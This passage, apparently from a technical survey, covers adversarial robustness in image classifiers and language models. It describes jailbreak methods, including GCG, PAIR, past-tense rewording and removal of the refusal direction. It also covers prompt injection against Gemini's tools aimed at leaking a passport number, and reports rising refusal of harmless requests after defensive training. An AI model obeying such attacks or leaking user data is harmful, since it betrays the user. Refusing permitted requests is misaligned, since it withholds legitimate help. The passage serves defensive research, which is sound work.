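Researchers often train against L2 changes of up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The far corners of the L∞ set are about three and a half times that distance from the original image, so the training doesn't cover them. If an attacker turns a single pixel from black to white, its three colour values each change by 1, which is about 32 times the L∞ limit, but the L2 distance is only √3 ≈ 1.73. An L2 limit of 1.74 permits both this change and the faint change to the whole picture, while the L∞ limit permits only the faint change. Warping can also break an L∞ limit, because moving a sharp edge by one pixel may turn black pixels white, even though a person would hardly notice.

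The most robust way to use the input also depends on the attack. The table shows how much an attack of size ε can reduce the margins of two linear classifiers that have the same margin on a clean picture. One puts a weight of 4 on a single input, and the other puts a weight of 1 on each of sixteen inputs.

| Attack of size ε | One weight of 4 | Sixteen weights of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 4ε | 16ε |
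| L2 | 4ε | 4ε |
| L1 | 4ε | 1ε |

Training on L∞ attacks favours the classifier with one large weight over the one with sixteen small weights, because sixteen weights let the attacker gain a little from every input. But an L1 attacker can concentrate the whole change on the input with the largest weight, so an L1 attack does four times as much damage to the classifier with one large weight as to the other. L2 attacks damage both equally. Neural networks aren't linear, so the example can't predict their scores, but it fits the observation that heavy L∞ training reduced accuracy under an L1 attack and that L2 training had fewer side effects.

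### When two kinds of robustness conflict

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh argued in 2019 that robustness to two types of attack can be incompatible, however much data or computation a developer has. They extended a task that Tsipras and colleagues had used to show a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. In that task, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature matches it 95% of the time. The average of 10,000 faint features is about +0.03 or −0.03, and its sign matches the label's about 99.9% of the time.

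The L∞ attacker in that task can reverse the faint features but hardly change the strong one. Tramèr and Boneh add an L1 attacker, who can change the features by a total of 2. That is enough to reverse the strong feature, from −1 to +1 or back, but spread over 10,000 faint features it would move their average by only 0.0002. A classifier can withstand either attacker, depending on which features it relies on. One that relies on the strong feature is correct 95% of the time under the L∞ attack but never under the L1 attack. Relying on the faint features instead makes it correct about 99.9% of the time under the L1 attack but almost never under the L∞ attack.

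No combination of features avoids this conflict. Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose faint features average about −0.03. This may be a positive example on which the L∞ attacker reversed the faint features, or a negative example on which the L1 attacker reversed the strong one. The attackers can make the two cases statistically identical, so the classifier must treat them alike, and any gain in accuracy on one is an equal loss on the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks can therefore add up to at most 100%, which random guessing also achieves.

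The conflict is total because the task has only two kinds of evidence and each attacker can reverse one of them. Photographs contain many kinds, and in the ImageNet-UA results a network trained on either L∞ or L2 attacks resisted the other fairly well. The argument shows that a conflict can exist, but a developer still has to train a network against both attacks and test it to find out how large the conflict is for real pictures.

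### Training on several perturbation sets

The obvious remedy is to train on the union of several perturbation sets, which contains every alteration that at least one of them permits. Kang and colleagues attacked each training picture in two ways and updated the network on whichever version gave the higher loss, which doubles the compute needed. In 2020, Pratyush Maini, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed combining the sets in a single attack. At each step, it tries a change under each distance limit and continues from the one that raises the loss most.

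Kang and colleagues found that training on L∞ and L2 attacks together barely improved robustness to new attacks over training on L2 alone. The jointly trained network that did best on the six unseen attacks had an average UAR of 50.9, compared with 50.7 for L2 training alone. That network was also less robust to the original L∞ attack than the best network trained only on L∞, scoring 81.5 compared with 89.1.

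Results were worse for other pairs. In the table, each attack has the same limit in joint training as in the specialist's training, apart from the additional L∞ limit.

| Training | UAR, L∞ | UAR, second attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 alone | 59 | 87 |
| L1 and L∞, limit 8 | 44 | 62 |
| Elastic alone | 31 | 91 |
| Elastic and L∞, limit 16 | 69 | 43 |

Adding L∞ attacks to elastic training improved robustness to L∞ attacks but reduced robustness to elastic ones, as expected if the two conflict. Adding L∞ attacks to L1 training reduced robustness to both L1 and L∞ attacks. A conflict between the attacks can't fully explain this, because the network trained only on L1 attacks scored higher on both. The joint training must also have failed to find a network as good as that one.

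Training with learned noise gave better results on CIFAR-10. In the 2023 benchmark, Kang and colleagues tested a method in which a second network learns what noise to add during training so that the classifier withstands L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. The classifier averaged 51.1% accuracy under eight attacks of other kinds. Kang and colleagues compare this with a baseline of 21.4%, but they also report 41.5% and 45.8% for networks of the same design trained on L∞ and L2 attacks. The gain is therefore probably closer to five or ten points than to thirty.

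Union training protects only against the kinds of attack a developer thinks of, and an attacker may find another. In continual robust training, developers can add newly discovered attacks later without retraining from scratch, but this helps only once the attack is known.

### Perceptual distance

A developer can try to define the set of all alterations that a person would consider small, instead of listing sets of permitted changes. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi tried this in perceptual adversarial training. They fed the clean and altered pictures into a trained image network and measured the distance between its activations. This distance, called LPIPS, matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. The attacker may change anything, including colours and shapes, as long as the distance stays within a limit.

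*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* gives results for two limits on CIFAR-10. The attacks in the last two columns do not appear by name in the training. One warps the picture. The other combines L∞, L2, warping and recolouring attacks, and succeeds if any of them does.

| Limit in training | Clean accuracy | L∞, 8 levels | Warping | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 5.8% | 2.1% |
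| 1 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 27.8% |

The smaller limit offered hardly any protection against warping. The larger one protected well, but lost 15 points of accuracy on clean pictures and 10 under the L∞ attack. Ordinary L∞ training of a smaller network gave 82.8% accuracy on clean pictures and 47.5% under the L∞ attack, but only 4.4% when the attacker could also use warping. Perceptual training can therefore protect against a broad range of attacks, but with a large loss of accuracy under the attack that developers usually train against.

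It is debatable whether this is protection against unseen attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* points out that the perceptual attack is stronger than the attacks in the test and that its perturbation set contains a large part of theirs. Much of the protection may therefore be against perturbations within the very wide set used in training. The network did not withstand that whole set either, since the strongest perceptual attack reduced the accuracy of the network trained with a limit of 1 to 9.8%, even at half that limit.

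The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA is a more independent test because other researchers designed its eight attacks. On a 100-class version of it, Kang and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 26.2% after perceptual training, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained on pixel distances. This gain of 3.6 percentage points is much smaller than the gain against warping on CIFAR-10.

### Rejecting low-confidence inputs

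A classifier could also decline to answer when it cannot label an input confidently. David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed confidence-calibrated adversarial training for this purpose in 2020. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give an attacked picture its correct label with high confidence. Their method teaches the network to be less confident as the alteration grows. The training target is the correct label for a clean picture and an equal probability for every class at the edge of the perturbation set. The system rejects any input for which the network's highest class probability is below a threshold.

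The method trains a network to become unsure towards the edge of the set, in the hope that it will remain unsure beyond it. If it does, rejection would also work against larger changes and against changes measured by other distances. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* describes the method as aiming to carry protection from L∞ training to stronger attacks. The training objective does not guarantee this, because the network is never trained on pictures from outside the set and could become confident again further out.

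On the original attack, the system rejects many altered pictures that an ordinary adversarially trained network would label correctly. This may be acceptable for a content filter that passes uncertain cases to a person, but a car that rejects a picture of an altered stop sign still hasn't detected that it should stop. The threshold also rejects some clean pictures, so a fair comparison has to report that share and count rejections separately from correct labels.

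Tests of a classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs must use attacks that search for confident wrong answers. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may find only a low-confidence error, which the threshold would catch, making the classifier look safer than it is. Tramèr's theorem on detectors applies here too, so a claim of a very large gain from rejection would imply an advance in ordinary robustness and needs strong evidence.

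### Variation regularisation

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* takes a more theoretical approach and asks when low loss on the training attack implies low loss on a stronger, unknown one. Call the training threat model S and the unknown one T, and suppose T permits everything that S permits and more. The classifier f consists of a feature extractor h, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a top layer g, which turns those numbers into scores for the classes. The paper defines the variation of h under a threat model N as

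V(h, N) = E [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ].

Variation is the largest L2 distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over all pictures. When variation is high, an attacker can move the features a long way.

The paper then proves a bound on the extra loss that the unknown attack can cause:

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

- L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models.
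- ρ is the most that the loss can rise per unit of change in the class scores.
- σ is the most that the class scores can change per unit of change in the features.

Both threat models include the unaltered picture, so the worst loss under S is at least the loss on the clean picture. The extra loss under T is therefore no larger than the rise in loss from the clean picture to the worst picture in T. The features of these two pictures differ by at most the variation under T, and ρ and σ convert that difference into a change in loss.

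The developer can't compute V(h, T), because T is unknown. The paper therefore assumes an expansion function s, which converts variation under S into an upper limit on variation under T:

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

Since s increases with its input, reducing the variation under the training attack also reduces the limit for the unknown one. Training adds the variation as a penalty:

loss = max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) + λ × max over x′, x″ in S(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

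The first term is ordinary adversarial training. To calculate the second term, the penalty, the developer runs another attack that alters two copies of the picture at once to make their features differ, which adds to the compute needed. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts.

The table shows accuracy before and after adding the penalty. The training attacks had limits of 8 levels for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. In the warping column, the attacker may use either the training attack or a warp. In the last column, the attacker may also use recolouring, an L∞ change of 12 levels or an L2 change of 1. Training included none of these added attacks.

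| Data and network | Training attack | Clean | Under training attack | With warping | With all additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 4.4% → 18.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2 | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | L∞ | 85.9% → 72.7% | 49.9% → 49.9% | 2.3% → 25.3% | 1.1% → 14.7% |
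| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 34.3% → 42.4% | 25.7% → 31.8% |

Unlike the larger perceptual limit, the penalty did not reduce accuracy under the original attack, but it reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 2.6 to 13.2 points. The gains varied by attack, and for the first network in the table, accuracy under the larger L2 attack fell from 24.9% to 24.4%. Even in the best result on CIFAR-10, an attacker who could choose from all the methods succeeded on about 85% of pictures.

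Combining the penalty with perceptual training worked better. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* reports that, with a perceptual limit of 0.5, accuracy under the combined L∞, L2, warping and recolouring attack rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. However, accuracy under the L∞ attack alone fell from 38.8% to 31.4%. In the 100-class test by Kang and colleagues, the same combination raised average accuracy under unseen attacks from 26.2% to 29.5%.

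The bound is a weaker guarantee than these gains might suggest. It limits the extra loss from the unknown attack, not the total loss. A network whose features never change has zero variation and zero extra loss, but it gives every picture the same label. The bound may also be too loose to be useful. Suppose h includes all the layers, so σ is 1, and the network uses the usual loss, for which ρ is at most √2. If an unknown attack can move the class scores by 3 on average, the bound allows the loss to rise by about 4.2. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the bound would not rule out a network that does worse than guessing.

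The weakest assumption is that a suitable expansion function exists. It may not exist if S contains only the clean picture, because variation under S is then always zero, whatever happens under T. The paper proves that one exists for certain linear feature extractors and L∞, L2 or similar limits, but doesn't prove this for neural networks. In measurements on 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 for each training attack, a straight line with a fairly small slope was enough to bound the variation under larger or additional L∞ and L2 changes. This supports the assumption for those attacks on that network, but doesn't guarantee that it holds for fog, stickers or attacks not yet invented.

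### Attacks made on adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training also affects attacks that transfer from one model to another. An attacker who can't see inside the target model can compute adversarial examples on a different network, the surrogate, and submit them to the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether adversarially trained networks make better surrogates. They trained 36 network designs on ImageNet against L∞ changes of up to 2 levels and compared them with normally trained versions.

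Testing every pair would have taken too much computation, so the researchers chose four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They attacked 2,000 pictures on each surrogate, using a method designed to produce examples that also work on other networks, with an L∞ limit of 16 levels. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on those pictures, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

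| Surrogate's training | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarial | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Examples made on adversarially trained surrogates were more effective than those made on ordinary surrogates, by about six points against ordinary targets and 35 points against adversarially trained ones. They were also more effective when the attack crossed between convolutional networks and vision transformers, the two main families of image network.

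Awad and colleagues think adversarial training leads different networks to rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, such as an ostrich's head and legs, while ordinary networks rely more on textures particular to each network. An attack on shared features would then work on many networks. They support this with a few example maps of which pixels influenced a network's answer, but these can only illustrate the idea. A stronger test would measure how similar two networks' features are and check whether that similarity predicts how well attacks carry over between them. Attacks carried over between some closely related designs even after ordinary training, which is consistent with the explanation.

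The attacks behind the 13.2% were eight times as large as those in training, and direct attacks of only 5 levels had already reduced all 36 adversarially trained networks below 13% accuracy. The result therefore does not show that adversarial training failed against attacks of the size it was meant to resist. Repeating the test with a limit of 2 levels would show whether the shared weakness also exists at that size.

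Awad and colleagues warn that widespread adversarial training could make networks more vulnerable by giving attackers powerful surrogates. But attackers can already train such surrogates themselves, so a defender gains little by avoiding the method for that reason. The greater concern is that many defended systems may share the same weaknesses. The results also matter when checking for gradient masking with attacks computed on an undefended network. In this experiment, such attacks left the defended networks with 48.1% accuracy, so a tester who used only those would have missed most of the damage that attacks from adversarially trained surrogates could do.

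## Which robustness carries over in language models

To test whether a language model's robustness carries over to new attacks, researchers change the program that writes the attack, the attack's place in the prompt or the strategy behind it, and measure how much protection remains. They can't train on one exactly defined perturbation set and test on another, as they can with image classifiers. Training usually protects against attacks similar to those used in training, and sometimes against attacks that look quite different. Fluent attacks tailored to the model after training still often succeed.

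### An experiment across model sizes

Howe and colleagues ran the largest systematic test, using the loop of attack and retraining described earlier. They trained classifiers from two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models share the same design and training text, and range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and were trained on far more text, and those used for adversarial training have 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

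The classifiers had six tasks, four of which both families did:

- decide whether an email is spam;
- decide whether a film review is positive;
- choose the more helpful of two chatbot conversations;
- choose the more harmless of two chatbot conversations;
- decide whether two passwords match (Pythia only);
- decide which of two words is longer (Pythia only).

A seventh task tested text generation. Qwen2.5 chat models received harmful questions, and another language model judged whether an attack had turned a refusal into an answer. Howe and colleagues did no adversarial training on this task.

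All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the text. The simplest repeatedly draws ten random tokens until the model makes a mistake or the budget runs out. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) also uses ten tokens, but it uses the model's gradient to guide which token it replaces in each round. BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the seven most damaging partial strings at each step. It needs no gradients. Howe and colleagues ran it at lower settings than its designers used, which made it faster but weaker.

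A model soon learned to resist a GCG attack of constant strength, so the researchers increased the attack's search from 8 to 64 iterations during training. They trained the largest Pythia model for 5 rounds and the smallest for 60, so that every size used a similar amount of compute.

Before adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and size made no difference when the task was comparing word lengths. In the generation task, robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the chat models' earlier refusal training, because larger models learn more from each example of it.

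### From one added string to another

Protection carried over well when the attacker ran the same algorithm for longer (degree 1). Models of every size trained against 64 iterations of GCG also became more robust to 128 iterations.

Training on GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, roughly in proportion to the protection they had gained against GCG. This transfer is close to degree 2, a new algorithm within the same perturbation set, although BEAST's strings are longer. However, as described earlier, training on random strings gave little protection against GCG.

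Howe and colleagues then moved the string, a change of degree 3 because the attacker now controls a different part of the input. When GCG inserted its tokens 90% of the way through the text, larger models kept most of their protection, while smaller ones improved more slowly during training or stopped improving. The model size needed depended on the task. The smallest Qwen2.5 model resisted the attack at the new position when sorting spam but not when judging harmlessness.

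No model reliably resisted a string added to the front of the text. This attack requires much more compute, so the researchers ran it only once per model, but the failure appeared at every model size. The models may have learned to give less weight to the end of the text, which would help against any string added there but not against one at the front. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but training on strings in random positions would show whether it is right.

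### Attack compute against defence compute

A developer can respond to stronger attacks with more training, and an attacker can respond to more training with a longer search. To see who gains, Howe and colleagues estimated how much compute GCG needs to reach a 2% success rate after each amount of adversarial training. With both quantities on logarithmic scales, the results lie near a straight line, which corresponds to

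A = k × Dˢ

Here A is the attack compute per input, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, k is a constant for the model, and s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, the attacker would have to double A whenever D doubled to keep the same success rate. The slope was below 1 for every model size, so a smaller proportional increase in A was enough.

If the slope is 0.5 and the developer uses 100 times as much compute for training, the attacker needs only 100^0.5 = 10 times as much compute. To make the attacker need 100 times as much, the developer would have to use 10,000 times as much. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack was BEAST or when the attack string was in a new position.

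A little adversarial training can still be worth the compute. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute originally used to train the model cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%.

Larger models may also change the balance. They needed more compute to reach a given level of robustness, though fewer training examples, but attacking them also took more compute, and the balance shifted in the defender's favour as size increased. If a developer switches to a model ten times as large and uses ten times as much compute for adversarial training, then at a slope of 0.5 the extra training multiplies the compute an attacker needs by about 3.2. If the larger size multiplied it by another 5, the attacker would need about 16 times as much compute, which is more than the defender's tenfold increase. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less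 compute than attack if the trend continues beyond the sizes they tested.

The comparison leaves out some compute on each side. The defence figure doesn't include the original training of the larger model, which takes far more compute than the adversarial training. But the developer trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment has to spend compute on every input. An attacker who finds one string that works on many inputs avoids most of that compute.

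Classifiers made the experiment possible because each text has one correct label and even tiny models can do the tasks. The results apply fairly directly to content filters, which are also classifiers. They apply less directly to chat models, which people usually attack with fluent requests rather than added strings. No test went beyond the first three degrees of newness, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the attack strategy changes.

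### Training on one family of jailbreaks

HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of jailbreaks, provided an early test on chat models. Its developers also proposed R2D2, a defence that trains a model to refuse harmful requests containing GCG strings and keeps updating those strings as the model changes. In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) ran R2D2 themselves and tested it on GCG and three kinds of attack absent from its training: PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another answers it; AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm; and a fixed set of templates written by people.

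The table gives attack success rates for Mistral-7B. An attack succeeds when a grading model judges the answer harmful. Each figure is the share of 400 requests on which the attack succeeded, averaged over three graders. Refusal training uses harmful requests paired with refusals, without any attacks.

| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in R2D2's training) | 63.5% | 57.5% | 22.7% |
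| AutoDAN | 77.4% | 50.1% | 27.4% |
| PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 39.5% |
| Human-written templates | 72.9% | 15.3% | 19.2% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of R2D2's gain over the undefended model against PAIR, and all of its gain against the templates. Training on strings added further protection against GCG and AutoDAN, but hardly any against attacks in which a language model rewrites requests in fluent prose. R2D2 also made the model more cautious in general. Before any of this training, Mistral-7B answered 92.4% of harmless requests that sound risky. That fell to 88.4% after refusal training and 80.0% after R2D2.

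On Llama-3-8B, R2D2 reduced GCG's success rate only from 27.1% to 22.5%, a surprisingly small drop given that R2D2 trains against GCG. Yu and colleagues tested R2D2 as a competitor to their own method, and better settings might have improved its results.

Refusal training can also miss much simpler changes. In 2024, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that several leading chat models would answer harmful requests reworded as questions about the past. GPT-4o refused nearly all of the requests when asked directly, but answered most of them when the researchers could try many rewordings. Questions about the future worked less well. The information requested was much the same, so the refusals must have depended partly on phrasing. The models hadn't generalised to the past tense from their training examples, but it doesn't seem especially hard to learn, since adding past-tense examples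 to the training data largely closed the gap in a model the two researchers fine-tuned. A developer can cover more such gaps by training on many strategies at once, as the next section discusses.

### Training Gemini against prompt injection

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few detailed accounts of adversarial training in a widely used commercial model. It describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore planted instructions while using tools such as email.

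The researchers began by generating varied conversations in which Gemini uses a tool and private details, such as a passport number, appear in the context. Three automated attack methods then searched for planted instructions that would make Gemini send those details to an attacker. A language model expanded the successful instructions into many thousands of variants. To get good training responses, the researchers added a warning to the prompt and kept the responses in which Gemini ignored the planted instructions and did what the user had asked. They fine-tuned Gemini on the attacked conversations paired with these responses, and also used reinforcement learning.

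The three attackers differ in how they write instructions and what feedback they use. TAP has a language model write and revise instructions in a branching search, using only Gemini's responses. Actor-Critic also writes fluent text, but a second model criticises each attempt, using the probability that Gemini will comply. Beam Search adds random tokens to a plain instruction and keeps those that raise this probability.

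In the final test, all three attacked the finished Gemini 2.5. The attack success rate is the share of held-out conversations in which the best instruction the attack found extracted the passport number. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Tool | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
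| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Protection against random tokens carried over completely to the new tool. Protection against fluent instructions was weaker from the start, and against TAP it almost disappeared when the tool changed. The average reduction of about 47% that Shi and colleagues report is the mean fall in percentage points across the six rows. An attacker who can choose would use TAP, whose success rate for the calendar tool fell by only about five points. TAP found its best instructions for Gemini 2.5 within 2,160 queries, fewer than the 2,700 and 4,320 for Gemini 2.0.

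The training had included attacks from all three algorithms. The email attacks were new mainly in that the attackers could fit their instructions to the finished model (degree 5). Gemini 2.5 looked much more robust in a test on old attacks. Shi and colleagues took 1,799 prompts containing instructions that had been fitted to Gemini 2.0, with five tools absent from the adversarial training. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

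The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made it more responsive to fluent attacks, in which case the training helped more than the table shows. Testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would separate the two effects and show whether the training reduced benign utility. The researchers saw no noticeable loss, and the model's score on a public leaderboard matched those of other leading models, but the same model might have scored higher without the training.

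A written warning after the retrieved text, telling the model not to reveal private information, stopped more attacks than the training did. With the warning, TAP's success rate on the calendar task was 10.8% against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues recommend adversarial training as one layer among several.

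### Perturbing activations instead of text

Searching for attacks in text is slow, and it finds only the kinds of attack that the search program can write. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by altering the model's activations. Let f be the model's earlier layers and g its later ones. The objective is

min over θ of E [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the objective of ordinary adversarial training, except that the change δ is added to the activations f(x) instead of the input x. Unlike words, activations can change by any small amount, so the developer can use PGD just as with images. The perturbations stand in for whatever a successful attack would do to the activations, though nobody expects a real attacker to change them directly.

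Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, explain why this training might protect against unknown attacks. A model's later layers represent an input in a more compressed and abstract form than the raw text or pixels, so many different inputs may produce the same internal failure. For example, a role-play and a string of odd tokens might both work by making the model represent a harmful request as harmless. A model that has learned to refuse in that internal state would resist both, even if the developer had thought of neither. PGD can also reach internal states that no real input produces. This widens the coverage, but some of the training may address failures that could never happen.

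The early results were much better for images than for text. Casper and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier and tested it on 18 kinds of attack absent from training, drawn from the work behind the ImageNet-UA benchmark. They plotted each method's best combinations of clean and robust accuracy and measured the area under the curve. Latent training increased this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of the networks trained on pixel changes became less robust to the new attacks. Latent training's advantage was only 1.1% for a language model that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on deceptive texts written by people. The choice of layer mattered, and Casper and colleagues chose the layers that gave high clean and robust performance, so the results may overstate the method's benefit.

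They also planted trojans in their models, which are unwanted responses to a particular trigger, learned from tampered training data. They found that under some settings, both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more likely to respond to its trojan when the data for that training didn't contain the trigger.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse harmful requests even when an attack altered their activations. For each request, the attack changed the activations in several layers to make one particular harmful answer more likely. It also made similar changes to the numbers that represent the input tokens. The training included no written jailbreaks, so every jailbreak in the test was new to the model.

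On Llama-3-8B, refusal training alone reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and the combined method reduced it to 0.9%. Refusal training alone raised PAIR's success rate from 8.9% to 14.3%, but the combined method lowered it to 3.3%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be lower.

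### Removing the signal to refuse

Yu and colleagues looked for the internal change that jailbreaks have in common. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction called the refusal feature, because earlier research had shown that models rely on it when they refuse. If r̂ is this direction scaled to length 1, the formula

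h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂

removes it from the activations h and leaves everything else unchanged.

In three chat models, successful jailbreaks from GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and the human-written templates all tended to push the activations away from the refusal feature. To test whether this was only a side effect, Yu and colleagues restored the feature to its usual level for harmful requests while leaving the jailbreak in the prompt, and success rates fell sharply. Suppressing the feature therefore seems to be a large part of how at least these four families of jailbreak work.

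Refusal-feature training uses this. During training, the developer removes the feature from some of the harmful requests and teaches the model to refuse them anyway, so that it learns to recognise harm from other evidence too. The developer recalculates the feature every few steps because it changes as the model learns, but doesn't need to search for a worst case.

Yu and colleagues compared their method with the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. The last attack removes the refusal feature directly, which requires access to the model's activations.

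| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training | Latent training | Refusal-feature training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 9.1% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 20.7% | 11.5% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Human-written templates | 7.1% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Removing the feature | 53.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% | 10.4% |

Both latent methods gave substantial protection against GCG. Refusal-feature training protected better against PAIR than the other method, whose released model did much worse than in its developers' own test, where PAIR had succeeded only 3.3% of the time. The two tests used different requests and graders, and the undefended model also did worse in the later one. But the reduction relative to the undefended model was smaller too. Latent training cut PAIR's success by about 63% in the developers' test and by 31% in the later one.

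AutoDAN and the templates barely tested Llama-3-8B, because they drew harmful answers less often than the undefended model gave them with no attack (10.4% of requests). The last row doesn't measure robustness to an unseen attack, because refusal-feature training uses almost the same alteration as that attack.

When refusal-feature training failed, GCG had often made the model answer in another language or in very informal English. Yu and colleagues calculated the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and they suggest using more varied instructions.

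### Simulating many kinds of jailbreak

Training with a single harmful answer or refusal direction may prepare the model for only one way of failing, usually direct compliance. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, therefore search for 64 perturbations at a time. They add each one to the activations in an early layer and measure how it shifts the activations ten layers later, averaged over several harmful requests. The search favours perturbations whose effects are large, consistent across requests and different from one another.

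It does this by maximising the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, for a matrix with one column per perturbation. For example, if there are two perturbations and each shifts the later activations by a distance of 3, the nuclear norm is √18 ≈ 4.2 when the shifts are in the same direction and 6 when they are at right angles. The search uses no information about what a harmful answer looks like, yet the perturbations it found produced role-play, computer code, replies in other languages and direct compliance. Chen and colleagues then trained the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these perturbations, and to answer ordinary requests as it had before.

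The table shows some of their results on Qwen2.5-7B. The attack rows give average harmfulness scores (lower is safer) rather than success rates. The last row gives the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused.

| Test | Undefended | Targeted latent training | Refusal-feature training | 64 perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| TAP | 34.3 | 17.7 | 15.1 | 11.6 |
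| Multilingual requests | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| Requests disguised as code | 23.3 | 19.9 | 18.9 | 6.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.6% | 21.5% | 16.7% | 12.5% |

In all three models studied, the older methods carried over well to multilingual requests but barely to requests disguised as code. The new method cut the remaining score for code by roughly half or more in each model. A further experiment supports the idea that the variety of perturbations is the reason. Training on the 64 most dissimilar perturbations out of 512 worked as well as training on all 512, while training on a single targeted one left the model much more vulnerable.

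TAP's fluent rewriting remained the most effective attack on the new method, as it was on Gemini, although the attacks there had different aims. The model also refused more than twice as many harmless requests as before training. This figure may understate the increase, because Chen and colleagues took some of their training prompts from the same benchmark, though they tested on different ones. They also ran the rival methods themselves, so the size of their method's advantage needs independent confirmation.

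*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) applies a similar idea but adds a separate mechanism to help the model refuse. The method simulates jailbroken activations, again without examples of jailbreaks, and trains the mechanism to push such activations back towards refusal while the model is running. Attack success rates were mostly below 5% across three language models and six established families of jailbreak. This is good evidence of robustness transfer at degree 4, a change of strategy, but tests on established families don't measure how well the mechanism would resist an attack designed to evade it.

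Chen and colleagues point out that latent training, including their own method, perturbs the activations and so covers only simple changes near the model's ordinary internal states. A real jailbreak may lead the model to more distant states, and an attacker who knows about the training could search for text that leads the model to those states. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, GCG and PAIR fitted their prompts to the model under attack, but they ran with standard settings and made no use of how the model had been trained. People can already find gaps in the training by hand. Sheshadri and colleagues found their model relatively hard to jailbreak, but still managed it with ordinary conversational prompts.

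## Finding a system's weaknesses automatically and training on them

Adversarial training needs a supply of attacks, and people can't write enough of them to cover every tool and task an agent may encounter. Developers therefore train one language model to attack another, then train the second on the attacks that succeeded. The number of successful attacks doesn't reliably predict how much protection training on them will give.

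### Learning to attack by trial

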